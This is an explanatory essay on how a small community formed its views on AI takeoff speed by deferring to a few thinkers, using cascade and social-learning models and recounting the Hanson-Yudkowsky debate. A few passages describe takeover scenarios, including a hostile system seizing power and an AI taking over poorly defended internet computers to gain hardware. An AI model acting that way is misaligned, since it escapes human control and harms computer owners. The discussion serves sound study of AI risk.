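# Deference to a few prominent thinkers in the formation of AI takeoff views

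## What people disagree about, and why they rely on others

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence advances from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A small community of researchers, funders and forum writers has argued for about two decades over how long that period would last, and many of its members formed their view by trusting a few people. The first were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Researchers who wrote reports for the funder Open Philanthropy joined them from 2020.

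Deferring to a few prominent thinkers about AI takeoff can be sensible, but it can also spread one person's mistake through a whole community. Much depends on whether people adopted those thinkers' reasons or only their conclusions.

### Takeoff and timelines

The idea behind takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander starts with a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of building the next AI system. A better assistant might do 5% of it, or 50%. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do virtually any mental work a human can, would do all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies. Each gain shortens the wait for the next, but people disagree about how much.

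In a fast takeoff, AI goes from human level to far beyond it in hours to months, with little warning in the wider economy. Early writers also called this "FOOM". In a slow takeoff, the same change takes years, and weaker systems visibly change the economy first. LessWrong's wiki entry *AI Takeoff* uses "hard" and "soft" for much the same distinction.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 that takeoff be called slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year (quoted in Barnett, 2020, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*). World output now takes twenty years or more to double. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has known.

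In the full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson distinguished the speed at which AI systems gain abilities from the speed at which they change the world, which people often confuse. Regulation could keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades, so AI could gain abilities quickly but change the world slowly. Regulation could also keep AI from having any economic effect until a hostile system seized power, and the world would then change all at once.

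Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, which is a separate question from how fast it will improve after that. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a writer at the safety research group Redwood Research put the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15% before. That estimate doesn't settle how fast AI would improve in 2029.

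People can therefore agree on the date and disagree about nearly everything after it. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives the example of three people who all expect that in mid-2028 AI will be able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. The first thinks AI will then improve itself past all human understanding within months, and will go on to produce centuries' worth of technology in weeks. The second expects the same transformation to take years, because self-improvement has to wait for robots and factories. The third is a sceptic who expects research to go modestly faster, with no takeoff. Short timelines have become common even among people who worry little about AI, and Cotra thinks most of the remaining disagreement about the danger is about what happens once AI can do this work.

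If a fast takeoff turns a six-month lead in AI into a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country can impose its will on the rest. A faster takeoff also leaves less time for clear warnings, as Davidson points out, and for safety work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous.

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be affect each other, and the relationship is easy to get backwards. Davidson notes that, for a fixed difficulty of building AGI, a faster takeoff implies a later arrival, because the weaker systems before it did less to speed up the work. Cotra expects people who believe in a slower takeoff to have longer timelines as well. These statements are compatible because Davidson holds the difficulty constant, while someone who thinks AI progress is hard throughout will expect takeoff to start late and proceed slowly.

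### The community and its money

Much of the argument took place on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in 2006. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009, and the wiki entry EA Forum's *LessWrong* records that his posts from Overcoming Bias were its seed content. He therefore wrote most of the founding texts of the forum where people went to discuss AI risk. He had turned to teaching people how to reason after making less headway than he wanted in AI safety research, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation originally called the Singularity Institute.

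The community's beliefs have consequences outside it because of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work in this period. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It has since become Coefficient Giving, and said when announcing the new name that it would keep funding effective altruist organisations. By July 2022 it had given $760,000 to LessWrong and the organisation that runs it, though two other funds had each given $2 million or more. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, wrote in *AI Timelines* (2021) that its technical reports on AI forecasting were meant to inform its grants. A funder that expects a takeoff of weeks has reason to pay for safety methods that work the first time, while one that expects years can pay for experiments on weaker systems and for slower work on policy.

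### Deference, with numbers

Deference means moving one's belief towards another person's because that person holds it, whatever their reasons for holding it. Michael Aird, a researcher and forum writer, set out the standard terms for a person's view before and after deferring in *Independent impressions* (2021). An independent impression is what a person would believe from the arguments and evidence alone. An all-things-considered view (Aird writes "belief") also gives weight to what other people think.

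Suppose someone spends a month reading about takeoff and concludes that there is a 20% chance it will be fast. A researcher she respects then tells her that he puts it at 80%, without saying why. She gives his judgement the same weight as her own and reports 50% to the next person who asks. Her independent impression is still 20%, but her all-things-considered view is 50%. She would also have reported 50% if the researcher had said 50% and she had simply adopted his number, so her listener can't tell what she made of the evidence or how far she deferred. If the listener takes her 50% for an independent reading of the evidence, he counts the researcher's opinion without knowing it, which is how an information cascade can begin.

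If the researcher had explained his reasons and she had found them good, her independent impression itself would have risen, and she would not have been deferring to anyone. Aird says explicitly that an independent impression can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they believe something.

Aird advises people to report their independent impression in discussion, labelled as such, and to act on their all-things-considered view. A commenter objected that acting on a shared all-things-considered view may lead everyone to work on the likeliest scenario, whereas if everyone acts on their own impression, the community's work is spread across the possibilities roughly as its opinions are. Aird replied that people differ in what they are good at, and that it would be very inefficient for everyone to form a well-informed impression of every question relevant to their careers.

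That answer is most of the general case for deferring, which the philosopher and mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt makes more formally in *Deferring* (2022). He argues that for most questions we can find somebody whose judgement would be better than ours if they knew the facts we know. In his view, anyone who wants accuracy above all, and will make the effort to find that person's view, should adopt it. The AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen observes in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) that one can become an expert on almost any small set of questions, but never on most of the questions one cares about. Takeoff arguments draw on computer hardware, growth economics and the evolution of the brain, and a donor choosing between causes may have a few evenings to study all of it. Even Garfinkel, who warns against deferring too much to Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI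 Risk Estimates* (2022), calls deference reasonable for people new to the arguments.

People who defer to someone adopt a belief without the reasoning behind it. Benson-Tilsen points out in *Dangers of deference* (2022) that they cannot update it correctly when they learn something new. Someone who believes in fast takeoff only because a researcher does won't know whether a shortage of chips should change their mind, and has to ask the researcher.

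### What makes takeoff a hard case

The study of AI takeoff is badly short of the things that give patients good grounds for trusting doctors. Medicine has results to check, a large profession, and second opinions from people who have never met the first doctor.

There is no past takeoff to compare forecasts with. Economic history is the nearest substitute, and Davidson used a data set reaching back to 5000 BC to compare the speed of each doubling of world output with the one before. Each of the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 was two to three times as fast as the previous one, while each of the five since then was less than twice as fast. He calls a takeoff fast if a doubling is at least four times as fast as the one before. The only plausible precedent for that is the beginning of farming. Both sides can cite it, believers in fast takeoff as proof that such jumps happen and doubters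 as evidence that they are rare, but a single uncertain case in seven thousand years is not enough to tell which side forecasts better.

People forecasting AI takeoff also lack quick feedback. Nuño Sempere (2023) notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that questions many years out allow few rounds of predicting, checking and improving. Success on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the coming months but might be a bad one for the coming decades.

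People also rely on others because specialists are scarce. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that no field of experts devoted itself to these questions, and he agreed with sceptics that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular. But he rejected their conclusion that one should wait for a mature field, because the field might arrive too late and because publishing a claim is a good way to attract refutations of it. Open Philanthropy sought criticism by having machine learning researchers and economists review several of its reports. Others came to trust the funder, but Karnofsky acknowledged that before the reports he and his colleagues had only vague versions of the arguments, "mostly or perhaps entirely picked up from other people".

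The specialists also know one another. In his acknowledgements, Davidson credits the researcher Carl Shulman with introducing many of the core ideas and thanks 27 people for feedback, among them Yudkowsky, Christiano, Cotra, Karnofsky and Cotton-Barratt. Yudkowsky and Christiano have argued opposite sides of the takeoff question for years, but a newcomer who hears the same view from three people on that list still cannot assume they reached it independently. Sam Clarke, who later surveyed the community about deference, guessed in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) that everything its members knew about timelines might come from the same ten or so people. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay also worried that experts on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse) are partly selected for their beliefs. People who think takeoff is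 a fantasy, for example, seldom make a career of studying it.

Cotton-Barratt recommends deferring early on in subjects that have something like agreed measures of progress, and admits to being more confused about subjects that don't. AI takeoff has no such measures. Specialists have thought about it for longer than their readers have, but nobody can yet show how much more accurate this has made them.

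### Three routes of influence

A thinker can shape many people's views by persuading them or by being trusted. If the thinker dropped a belief without explanation, readers who had followed the argument and found it sound would keep the belief, while readers who had relied on trust should drop it too.

Finally, prominent thinkers influence even their opponents by setting the questions people ask and the words they ask them in. The LessWrong writer Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, credits Christiano with popularising "slow takeoff" for what Raemon would call a smooth one. Christiano also happened to expect long timelines. Raemon thinks a smooth takeoff could easily happen sooner than a sharp one, because AI would speed up AI research from early on, and that the label has led people on LessWrong to spend a great deal of time misunderstanding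 each other. Even the phrase "independent impression", which people use when trying to resist deference, came from a prominent thinker. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces it to a discussion on Overcoming Bias in which Yudkowsky suggested it.

Prominent thinkers' choice of questions can matter more than their choice of words. Benson-Tilsen describes "founder effects" that Yudkowsky had on the people working to reduce AI risk, who seem to have put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing the world not to build AGI. When people asked Benson-Tilsen in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, he would explain how it might help people control an AI's values. He now wishes he had said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, though he adds that his explanation was true and useful.

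Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing critic of Yudkowsky's strategy, replied that the limits of human expertise could not excuse this. He argued that someone about to spend a career on AI risk had time to study the strategic questions first, and said that several of Yudkowsky's mistakes had looked obvious to him at the time. Benson-Tilsen answered that each of those questions could take a whole career to study. Dai's objection is much weaker against a donor who has only a few evenings to study the questions than against full-time researchers.

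The three routes are often hard to tell apart from outside. A person who gives technical reasons for expecting a fast takeoff may have been convinced by them, or may have trusted whoever presented them and now repeats them as justification. A commenter on Clarke's post thought that technical evidence heard from others is "nearly always disguised testimonial evidence", since the speaker has already filtered which arguments get through. That goes too far, because by the same standard students would learn almost everything by deference. But another commenter there recalled reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015, finding that the model made sense, and mostly deferring to him anyway because he was so much smarter. Several people in these discussions also reported that their own impressions and the views they had borrowed became mixed over time. A forum post or a survey answer seldom shows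 whether the person would keep the belief if the argument failed or if its author changed their mind, which is what would settle the matter.

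## How copying can mislead a small group

When people can't tell borrowed opinions from independent ones, they can mislead one another even if nobody reasons badly. Economists showed this in 1992 with models of information cascades, in which each person copies those before them and ignores their own evidence. Once a cascade starts, further agreement adds no information, so the shared view of hundreds of people may rest on little more evidence than the first two had.

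### Four people in a queue

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people deciding in turn whether to adopt a practice. Each person has a private piece of evidence, or signal, that points to the right choice with probability p > 1/2. Each also sees all earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them. At the start, adopting and rejecting are equally likely to be right, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

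Suppose the members of a forum take turns saying whether they expect a fast or a slow takeoff, and each has a piece of evidence that is right 60% of the time. Ruth goes first and says "fast" because her evidence points that way. Sam goes next, and he can infer Ruth's evidence from her answer. If his evidence also points to fast, he agrees with her, and if it points to slow, the two pieces cancel out and he flips a coin. Suppose he also says "fast".

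Tara comes third, and her evidence points to slow. It cancels out Ruth's, which leaves Sam's declaration. Sam would certainly have said "fast" if his evidence pointed that way, but only half the time if it pointed to slow, so his declaration still slightly favours fast. Tara therefore puts the probability of fast at 53%. Given what she knows, she is right to say "fast" even though her own evidence points to slow.

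Uma, who is fourth, realises that Tara would have said "fast" whatever her evidence was, so she learns nothing from Tara's answer. She faces the same choice that Tara did, and so does everyone after her.

The chance that the group settles on the right answer depends on what happens with each pair of speakers. Suppose takeoff will in fact be fast. Ruth and Sam both say "fast" if both have correct evidence, which has probability p², or if only Ruth does and Sam's coin lands on fast, which has probability p(1−p)/2. Together these come to p(1+p)/2. With probability p(1−p) they disagree, their declarations cancel out, and the next person starts afresh. The long-run chance of a correct cascade is therefore p(1+p)/2 divided by 1−p(1−p), the chance that a pair starts any cascade at all:

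$$\frac{p(1+p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

At p = 0.6 this is about 63%. One person judging alone would be right 60% of the time, so the queue gains three percentage points, however long it is. A majority of 101 people judging independently would be right about 98% of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. As Estlund states it in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, if voters are independent and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the majority's reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

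Cascades also start fast. At p = 0.6, the first two people start one 76% of the time, and after ten people fewer than one queue in a thousand has no cascade. Better evidence makes wrong cascades less common, but even at p = 0.75 about 19% of cascades are wrong.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a starker example with two restaurants. A hundred diners start out knowing there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is the better one. Ninety-nine of them also have private evidence for B, but the one with evidence for A chooses first. The second diner's evidence cancels out the first's, so she goes by the 51% and chooses A. Everyone after her reasons the same way, and they all eat at A even though their combined evidence overwhelmingly favours B.

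The second diner chose sensibly for herself, but her choice hid her evidence from everyone behind her. Banerjee calls this harm to others a "herd externality", and he shows that a group may do better if its first few members must choose without seeing each other's choices. Aird's advice to share independent impressions in discussion has much the same purpose.

A respected first speaker can make the group less accurate. Suppose Ruth is right 61% of the time, everyone else is right 60% of the time, and they all know it. Sam should then copy Ruth whatever his own evidence, and so should everyone after him. The group is right 61% of the time, slightly less often than if Ruth were no better than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like Ruth fashion leaders, and find it plausible that the best-informed person will often decide first. Yudkowsky was writing about takeoff before most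 of the community existed, and at least some readers deferred to him.

### Stating probabilities instead of taking sides

A strict cascade depends on people revealing very little. When Tara says "fast", nobody can tell that she puts the probability at 53%. But writers on takeoff often give probabilities, and many publish long arguments for them. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if people could see the earlier evidence as well as the earlier choices, a long enough run of contrary evidence would change the group's view.

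Sharing exact probabilities can have the same effect. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) credits the economist In Ho Lee with showing that rational people who reveal their precise beliefs almost surely converge on the truth. After Ruth and Sam have both reported evidence for fast, the running probability of fast is 69%. Tara would then say 60% if her evidence pointed to slow and 77% if it pointed to fast, so Uma can work out Tara's evidence from her number.

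But this only works if Uma knows that Tara has already counted Ruth and Sam. Eyster and Rabin asked what happens if everyone treats each stated belief as reflecting only the speaker's own evidence. The third person then counts the first person's evidence twice, once directly and once through the second person. The fourth person counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times.

The table shows their rule applied to five people, each with evidence that is right 60% of the time. The first two have evidence for a fast takeoff, and the next three have evidence for a slow one.

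| Speaker | Own evidence | Stated chance of fast, if all allow for what earlier speakers had heard | Stated chance of fast, if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | fast | 60% | 60% |
| Sam | fast | 69% | 69% |
| Tara | slow | 60% | 69% |
| Uma | slow | 50% | 84% |
| Vic | slow | 40% | 96% |

Three of the five pieces of evidence favour a slow takeoff, but by the last column Vic is almost certain of a fast one, even though nobody has hidden a number or lied.

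In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, naive groups became certain of the wrong answer about 11% of the time, in a setting where rational groups always reach the truth. *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) repaired a gap in their proof that naive groups always end in certainty, and the conclusion stands. Eyster and Rabin also considered three people who take turns forever and get new evidence each time. Each could learn the truth alone, but they can all become certain of something false if they listen naively to one another. A small community whose members read each other's posts for years is in a similar position.

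Rational groups, by contrast, are seldom both confident and wrong. A rational person who starts at even odds has at most a (1−q)/q chance of coming to assign probability q or more to the false answer, which is about 1% for q = 0.99. If a community turned out to have been nearly certain of a false view of takeoff, double counting would be a much better explanation than a rational cascade.

Anyone who gives an all-things-considered view without labelling it makes this mistake more likely, as the woman who reported 50% did in the earlier example. According to Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022), summarising later work by Eyster and Rabin, rational people in nearly every setting should limit how much they imitate others, because earlier imitation has already made the group's behaviour massively redundant.

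### What a hundred opinions are worth

Double counting does not require a queue. Suppose n people each estimate the chance of a fast takeoff, their errors have the same variance σ², and any two of those errors have correlation r. At r = 0 one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and at r = 1 everyone makes the same error. The average of their estimates has an error variance of σ²(1+(n−1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

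$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 100 opinions and r = 0.3, the effective number is about 3.3. The first ten account for 2.7 of that, so the other ninety add little more than half an opinion. Adding thousands more would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

A correlation of 0.3 isn't extreme. It would arise if one influence that everybody shared, such as a famous essay, accounted for 30% of the variance in a typical person's error. Someone who treated the hundred opinions as independent would expect the error of their average to be a tenth the size of one person's error, but it would be more than half the size.

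Nobody appears to have measured r for opinions about takeoff, and it cannot be estimated from agreement alone, because people also agree when they are all right. Even without r, the number of sources gives an upper limit. Clarke guessed that the community's knowledge of timelines might come from the same ten or so people. If so, and if those ten are about equally reliable, the community's opinions on timelines are worth at most about ten independent ones, and fewer if the ten influenced each other.

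### Networks with a few influential people

The effective-number formula treats everyone alike, but Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied groups in which some people get more attention than others. In each round of their model, everyone adopts a weighted average of the opinions of the people they listen to, sometimes including their own. The weights never change, and nobody corrects for hearing the same opinion through several people.

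In a connected group, opinions normally settle into a consensus, a weighted average of the opinions people started with. Golub and Jackson call a person's weight in that average the person's influence. A person gains more influence from the trust of influential people than from the trust of people with little influence.

Golub and Jackson proved that when starting opinions are independent and right on average, the consensus of a growing group approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. The consensus does not approach the truth if a small set of people that stops growing as the group expands always keeps at least a fixed share of everyone else's attention, directly or through intermediaries. The errors of those few people remain in the consensus even when the group is large enough for most other individual errors to cancel out.

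One of their examples has a single leader. In each round, every follower gives the leader's opinion a weight of 1−ε and their own a weight of ε. The leader gives a total weight of δ to the followers and keeps the rest for himself. His influence on the final consensus is then

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon+\delta}$$

The leader's share of the consensus doesn't depend on the number of followers. If followers give the leader a tenth of their weight in each round, and he gives them a tenth of his, his starting opinion still makes up half of the consensus. If he gives them a hundredth, it makes up 91%. Followers who think they defer only a little can end up with mostly the leader's view because they defer again in every round.

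Deferring heavily to one person can waste much of what the rest of a group knows. The variance of a weighted average depends on the squares of the weights, and a half squared is a quarter. If everyone starts out equally accurate, a consensus in which one person has half the influence is no more accurate than the average of four independent opinions, even if that person has ten thousand followers.

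But some people may start out more accurate than others. Golub and Jackson make an exception for prominent people whose information "dominates that of the rest of society", and anyone who defends deferring heavily to Yudkowsky or to Open Philanthropy's researchers needs something like that exception. They also found that a society whose segments follow different leaders can reach the truth if the segments are connected. On takeoff, this community had Yudkowsky and Christiano arguing opposite sides, which is healthier than having one leader, but two is still very few. The model also overstates the risk, because real people can stop listening to someone who keeps getting things wrong, although on takeoff they have had few results to judge by.

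### When a second opinion is evidence

Agreement can still be evidence when one person has influenced another. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman explains when a novice should count a second expert's agreement as further evidence. He begins with a guru whose followers slavishly believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, however many followers there are and however reliable the guru is.

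Let X be the event that one expert believes a claim H, and Y the event that a second expert believes it. Once we know X, Goldman argues, Y is further evidence for H only if

$$P(Y \mid X, H) > P(Y \mid X, \text{not-}H)$$

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. If she would agree with Yudkowsky 80% of the time whether or not he was right, her agreement adds no evidence, even though she sometimes disagrees with him. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If she would agree 80% of the time when he was right and only 40% when he was wrong, her agreement would double the odds that he was right.

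A second expert's agreement with the first adds evidence if she would probably have noticed a serious mistake. She could do so by investigating the question separately, or by listening to his reasons, thinking of objections he never considered, and finding that they fail. The agreement of someone whom Yudkowsky or Davidson persuaded may therefore count as further evidence. An economist checking the growth equations in Davidson's report might well notice a serious mistake, but a newcomer who found the report impressive probably wouldn't.

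Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that dependent opinions are not in general worthless, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey made a related objection, which Barnett illustrates in *Belief Dependence* with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer only after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. His copying is some evidence that Beth is reliable, and therefore that her answer is right.

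If a hundred capable people separately decided to trust Yudkowsky on AI takeoff, they would have made a hundred assessments of him, but the only assessment of takeoff would be his own. Their trust seems to be evidence that he is reliable, but even the best such evidence can't make his view more reliable than he is. People may also trust him because others do, and the researcher Richard Ngo has worried about roughly this kind of circular deference.

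Barnett's own test is whether we could have predicted the agreement. If Beth's answer lets us predict Chad's with certainty, the two answers together are worth only as much as one. This applies even when nobody has copied anyone. In Barnett's example, Dawn judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, and millions of other people judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a particular chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should put the odds at about even, because the millions have all applied the same method to the same chicken.

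Two forecasters who both extrapolate from trends in computing power may reach the same date without having met, but they still share any error in the method. People can also influence each other without making their opinions dependent. Estlund argues that the presence of opinion leaders does not easily rule independence either in or out. A newcomer trying to count opinions on takeoff therefore needs to know how people reached them, not just who has read whom.

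### Where the models fit

People in the community have worried about this too. On 13 March 2019, LessWrong users posted a series of questions, listed on the site's *Information cascades* page, about how much harm cascades do, which fields they affect and how to respond to them. The organisers offered up to $800 in prizes and admitted that they could reason about the harm only qualitatively. They also asked whether the problem goes away when people estimate a quantity instead of choosing between two options. Their definition of "information cascade" was broader than the economists'. It covered any case in which people update on each other's beliefs without sharing the causes of those beliefs, including the double counting that Eyster and Rabin describe.

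Strict cascades are more likely in what people do than in what they write. Someone writing a forum post can give a probability of 53%, but a person either takes a job or doesn't, and a funder either makes a grant or doesn't. Benson-Tilsen worked on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky did. Someone who saw only his choice of work could easily have mistaken it for a second, independent judgment in favor of that line of research.

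The models' treatment of evidence fits takeoff research less well. Each of Banerjee's diners has private information, whereas people who study takeoff mostly read the same papers and look at the same economic history, and differ mainly in how they judge them. When they copy each other, little private information is lost, but they are less likely to spot a flaw in an argument that everyone has read.

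Bikhchandani and colleagues also found that cascades break easily. Even after millions have joined in, one piece of public evidence slightly weaker than a single person's private signal can make people consult their own evidence again. With p = 0.75 and no public evidence, the chance of ending up in the correct cascade is 81%. It rises to 86% if an average of one public signal arrives for every thousand people, and to 98% if ten do. The community had hardly any such public evidence for most of the period in which it formed its views on takeoff.

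This fragility helps distinguish a rational cascade from other causes of agreement. People also conform because dissenters are penalized or because they like to fit in, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that such conformity becomes harder to break as more people join. Naive double counting also makes people more confident over time. If a takeoff view survived several pieces of contrary public evidence, its holders were probably not in a rational cascade. They might have been convinced by the arguments, been afraid to disagree, or counted the same few opinions many times.

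## The early arguments for fast takeoff, 1999 to 2018

Yudkowsky expected a sudden takeoff years before he published a detailed case for one. In 1999, aged about twenty, he described a race between superintelligence and nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and guessed that the nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his small team at the Singularity Institute to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel quotes both forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. The core idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

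The best-known version of the argument dates from late 2008, when Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated it for several weeks on Overcoming Bias. They debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and MIRI published both exchanges as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander (2022) recalls following the 2008 debate when he was new to the community. He compares it to the Lincoln-Douglas debates in its standing among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits.

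### A program that rewrites itself

In 2008 Yudkowsky claimed that AI would improve enormously within weeks or hours, and that it would do so locally, meaning that one project's AI would outgrow the rest of the world. In 2011 he described the scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team adds a few deep insights to other researchers' published work and writes a program smart enough to reprogram itself, and the program then makes the remaining improvements itself.

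His main reason was that the processes behind past progress had barely improved themselves. Evolution produced cats and dinosaurs while its own workings stayed almost the same. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. If an AI could redesign its own thinking, each improvement would help it find the next one sooner.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. The money grows exponentially if the owner reinvests the interest, but total income grows only linearly if the owner spends it. He expected self-improvement to be less orderly. Either each improvement would lead to too few further ones and the process would peter out, or the AI would "go FOOM". He thought a gentle takeoff was unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

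That last step is weaker than it looks. Let I be the AI's intelligence, and suppose it improves at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{\,b}$$

If b is greater than 1, intelligence reaches infinity in finite time. If b is exactly 1, growth is exponential, but the doubling time could be ten minutes or ten years, depending on c. If b is between 0 and 1, the AI keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last, so steady growth is possible across a range of values of b. Yudkowsky distrusted such formulas because he expected real progress to come in jumps and to hit bottlenecks, which feedback would amplify. He may be right, but then the feedback loop alone doesn't determine the speed of takeoff.

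He also thought a mind would need little computing power. He suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's, though he called this a very rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it". One reason was that brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor of the time could perform two billion steps in that time. In 2011 he guessed that researchers still needed about ten major insights into intelligence.

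Yudkowsky expected the AI to acquire more hardware later. In one of his examples, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, and the extra hardware alone might be enough to start a rapid takeoff.

### Genomes, chimpanzees and evolution

Yudkowsky argued from the size of the human genome that a few insights might be enough. The genome would fill about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90% of it to be junk. The rest has to specify the whole body, so the brain's inborn design must be fairly compact. A program that learns as well as a human might therefore be short too. But a short program can be very hard to find, and evolution took billions of years to produce this one. We also can't infer from the genome's size how much computing a brain does while it learns, or how much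 of an adult's ability comes from experience and teaching.

The chimpanzee argument has stayed in use longer. Humans and chimpanzees split about five million years ago, which Yudkowsky considered too little time for evolution to build much complex new machinery in the brain. Yet only humans do science. He inferred that a small change in design can cause an enormous change in ability, and that an AI might cross a similar threshold abruptly. In 2008 he said that the comparison only "lightly suggests" such a threshold.

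Hanson attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture. Once our ancestors could pass on what they learned through language, knowledge accumulated over generations without each brain having to be much better. Yudkowsky asked why nobody can raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist. Hanson answered that people have managed to domesticate very few animals. That might explain why chimpanzees do no simple jobs for us, but it hardly explains why even a cooperative one would fail at physics. The comparison shows that a modest biological change can have large effects, but not how much of the effect came from individual brains and how much from what those brains could then share.

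Yudkowsky's third argument was based on evolution, a simple, slow process with no foresight that yet produced the human mind. He argued that intelligent designers should be able to do far better, since a programmer can design in an afternoon the kind of complex machine that takes evolution millions of years. The human brain is unlikely to be the best possible design, but evolution ran its process on vast numbers of animals, so its success could equally suggest that finding intelligence takes an enormous amount of trial and error. Hanson accepted that there were substantial improvements to find, but he didn't think the argument showed how quickly anyone would find them.

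In 2022, Garfinkel judged these arguments far too weak to support the forecast that a small amount of code running on a small amount of hardware would transform the world economy almost overnight. That seems right. They better support the claim that machines can eventually far exceed human ability, which Hanson did not dispute.

### Hanson's counter-case

Hanson thought that machines able to do human work could make the world economy double every year or faster, perhaps every month, which most people would not call gradual. He objected mainly to the idea that one small project could pull ahead of everyone else.

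Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In the 1960s his team built early versions of the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, partly to make itself better at inventing such things. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights from many builders and users, as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough, because they did not change the inventors' brains.

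Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, the general design that lets a mind learn, while Hanson thought it was mostly content, the huge store of facts, skills and routines that a mind has built up. Hanson compared minds to cities. A better-planned city built in the desert would attract few people, because New York's value lies in everything already there. He argued that an AI in a basement would likewise start far behind the world's accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could read that knowledge off the internet.

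Hanson also attributed more of AI's progress to computing power. In 2011 he argued that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale, and that recent ones came from combining large amounts of data and many small contributions. Neither man was describing today's neural networks, which has complicated later attempts to judge who was right.

Hanson's argument about competition relied on economic history. He counted three great jumps in growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farmers spread partly by taking land and partly because their neighbours copied them, and the first industrial regions gained only a modest lead. Hanson thought later gains were shared more equally because know-how leaked more easily between groups. He expected AI firms to hire each other's staff, share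 standards and buy each other's parts, so a firm working in secret would have to outdo the combined progress of all the others. Faster chips would not help it, since every firm could buy them.

Yudkowsky thought farming and industry were the wrong comparison because neither had changed the minds doing the inventing. He thought the relevant precedents were the origin of life and the rise of human intelligence. This dispute was hard to settle because there were only three or four such events over billions of years, and people could choose which ones to count.

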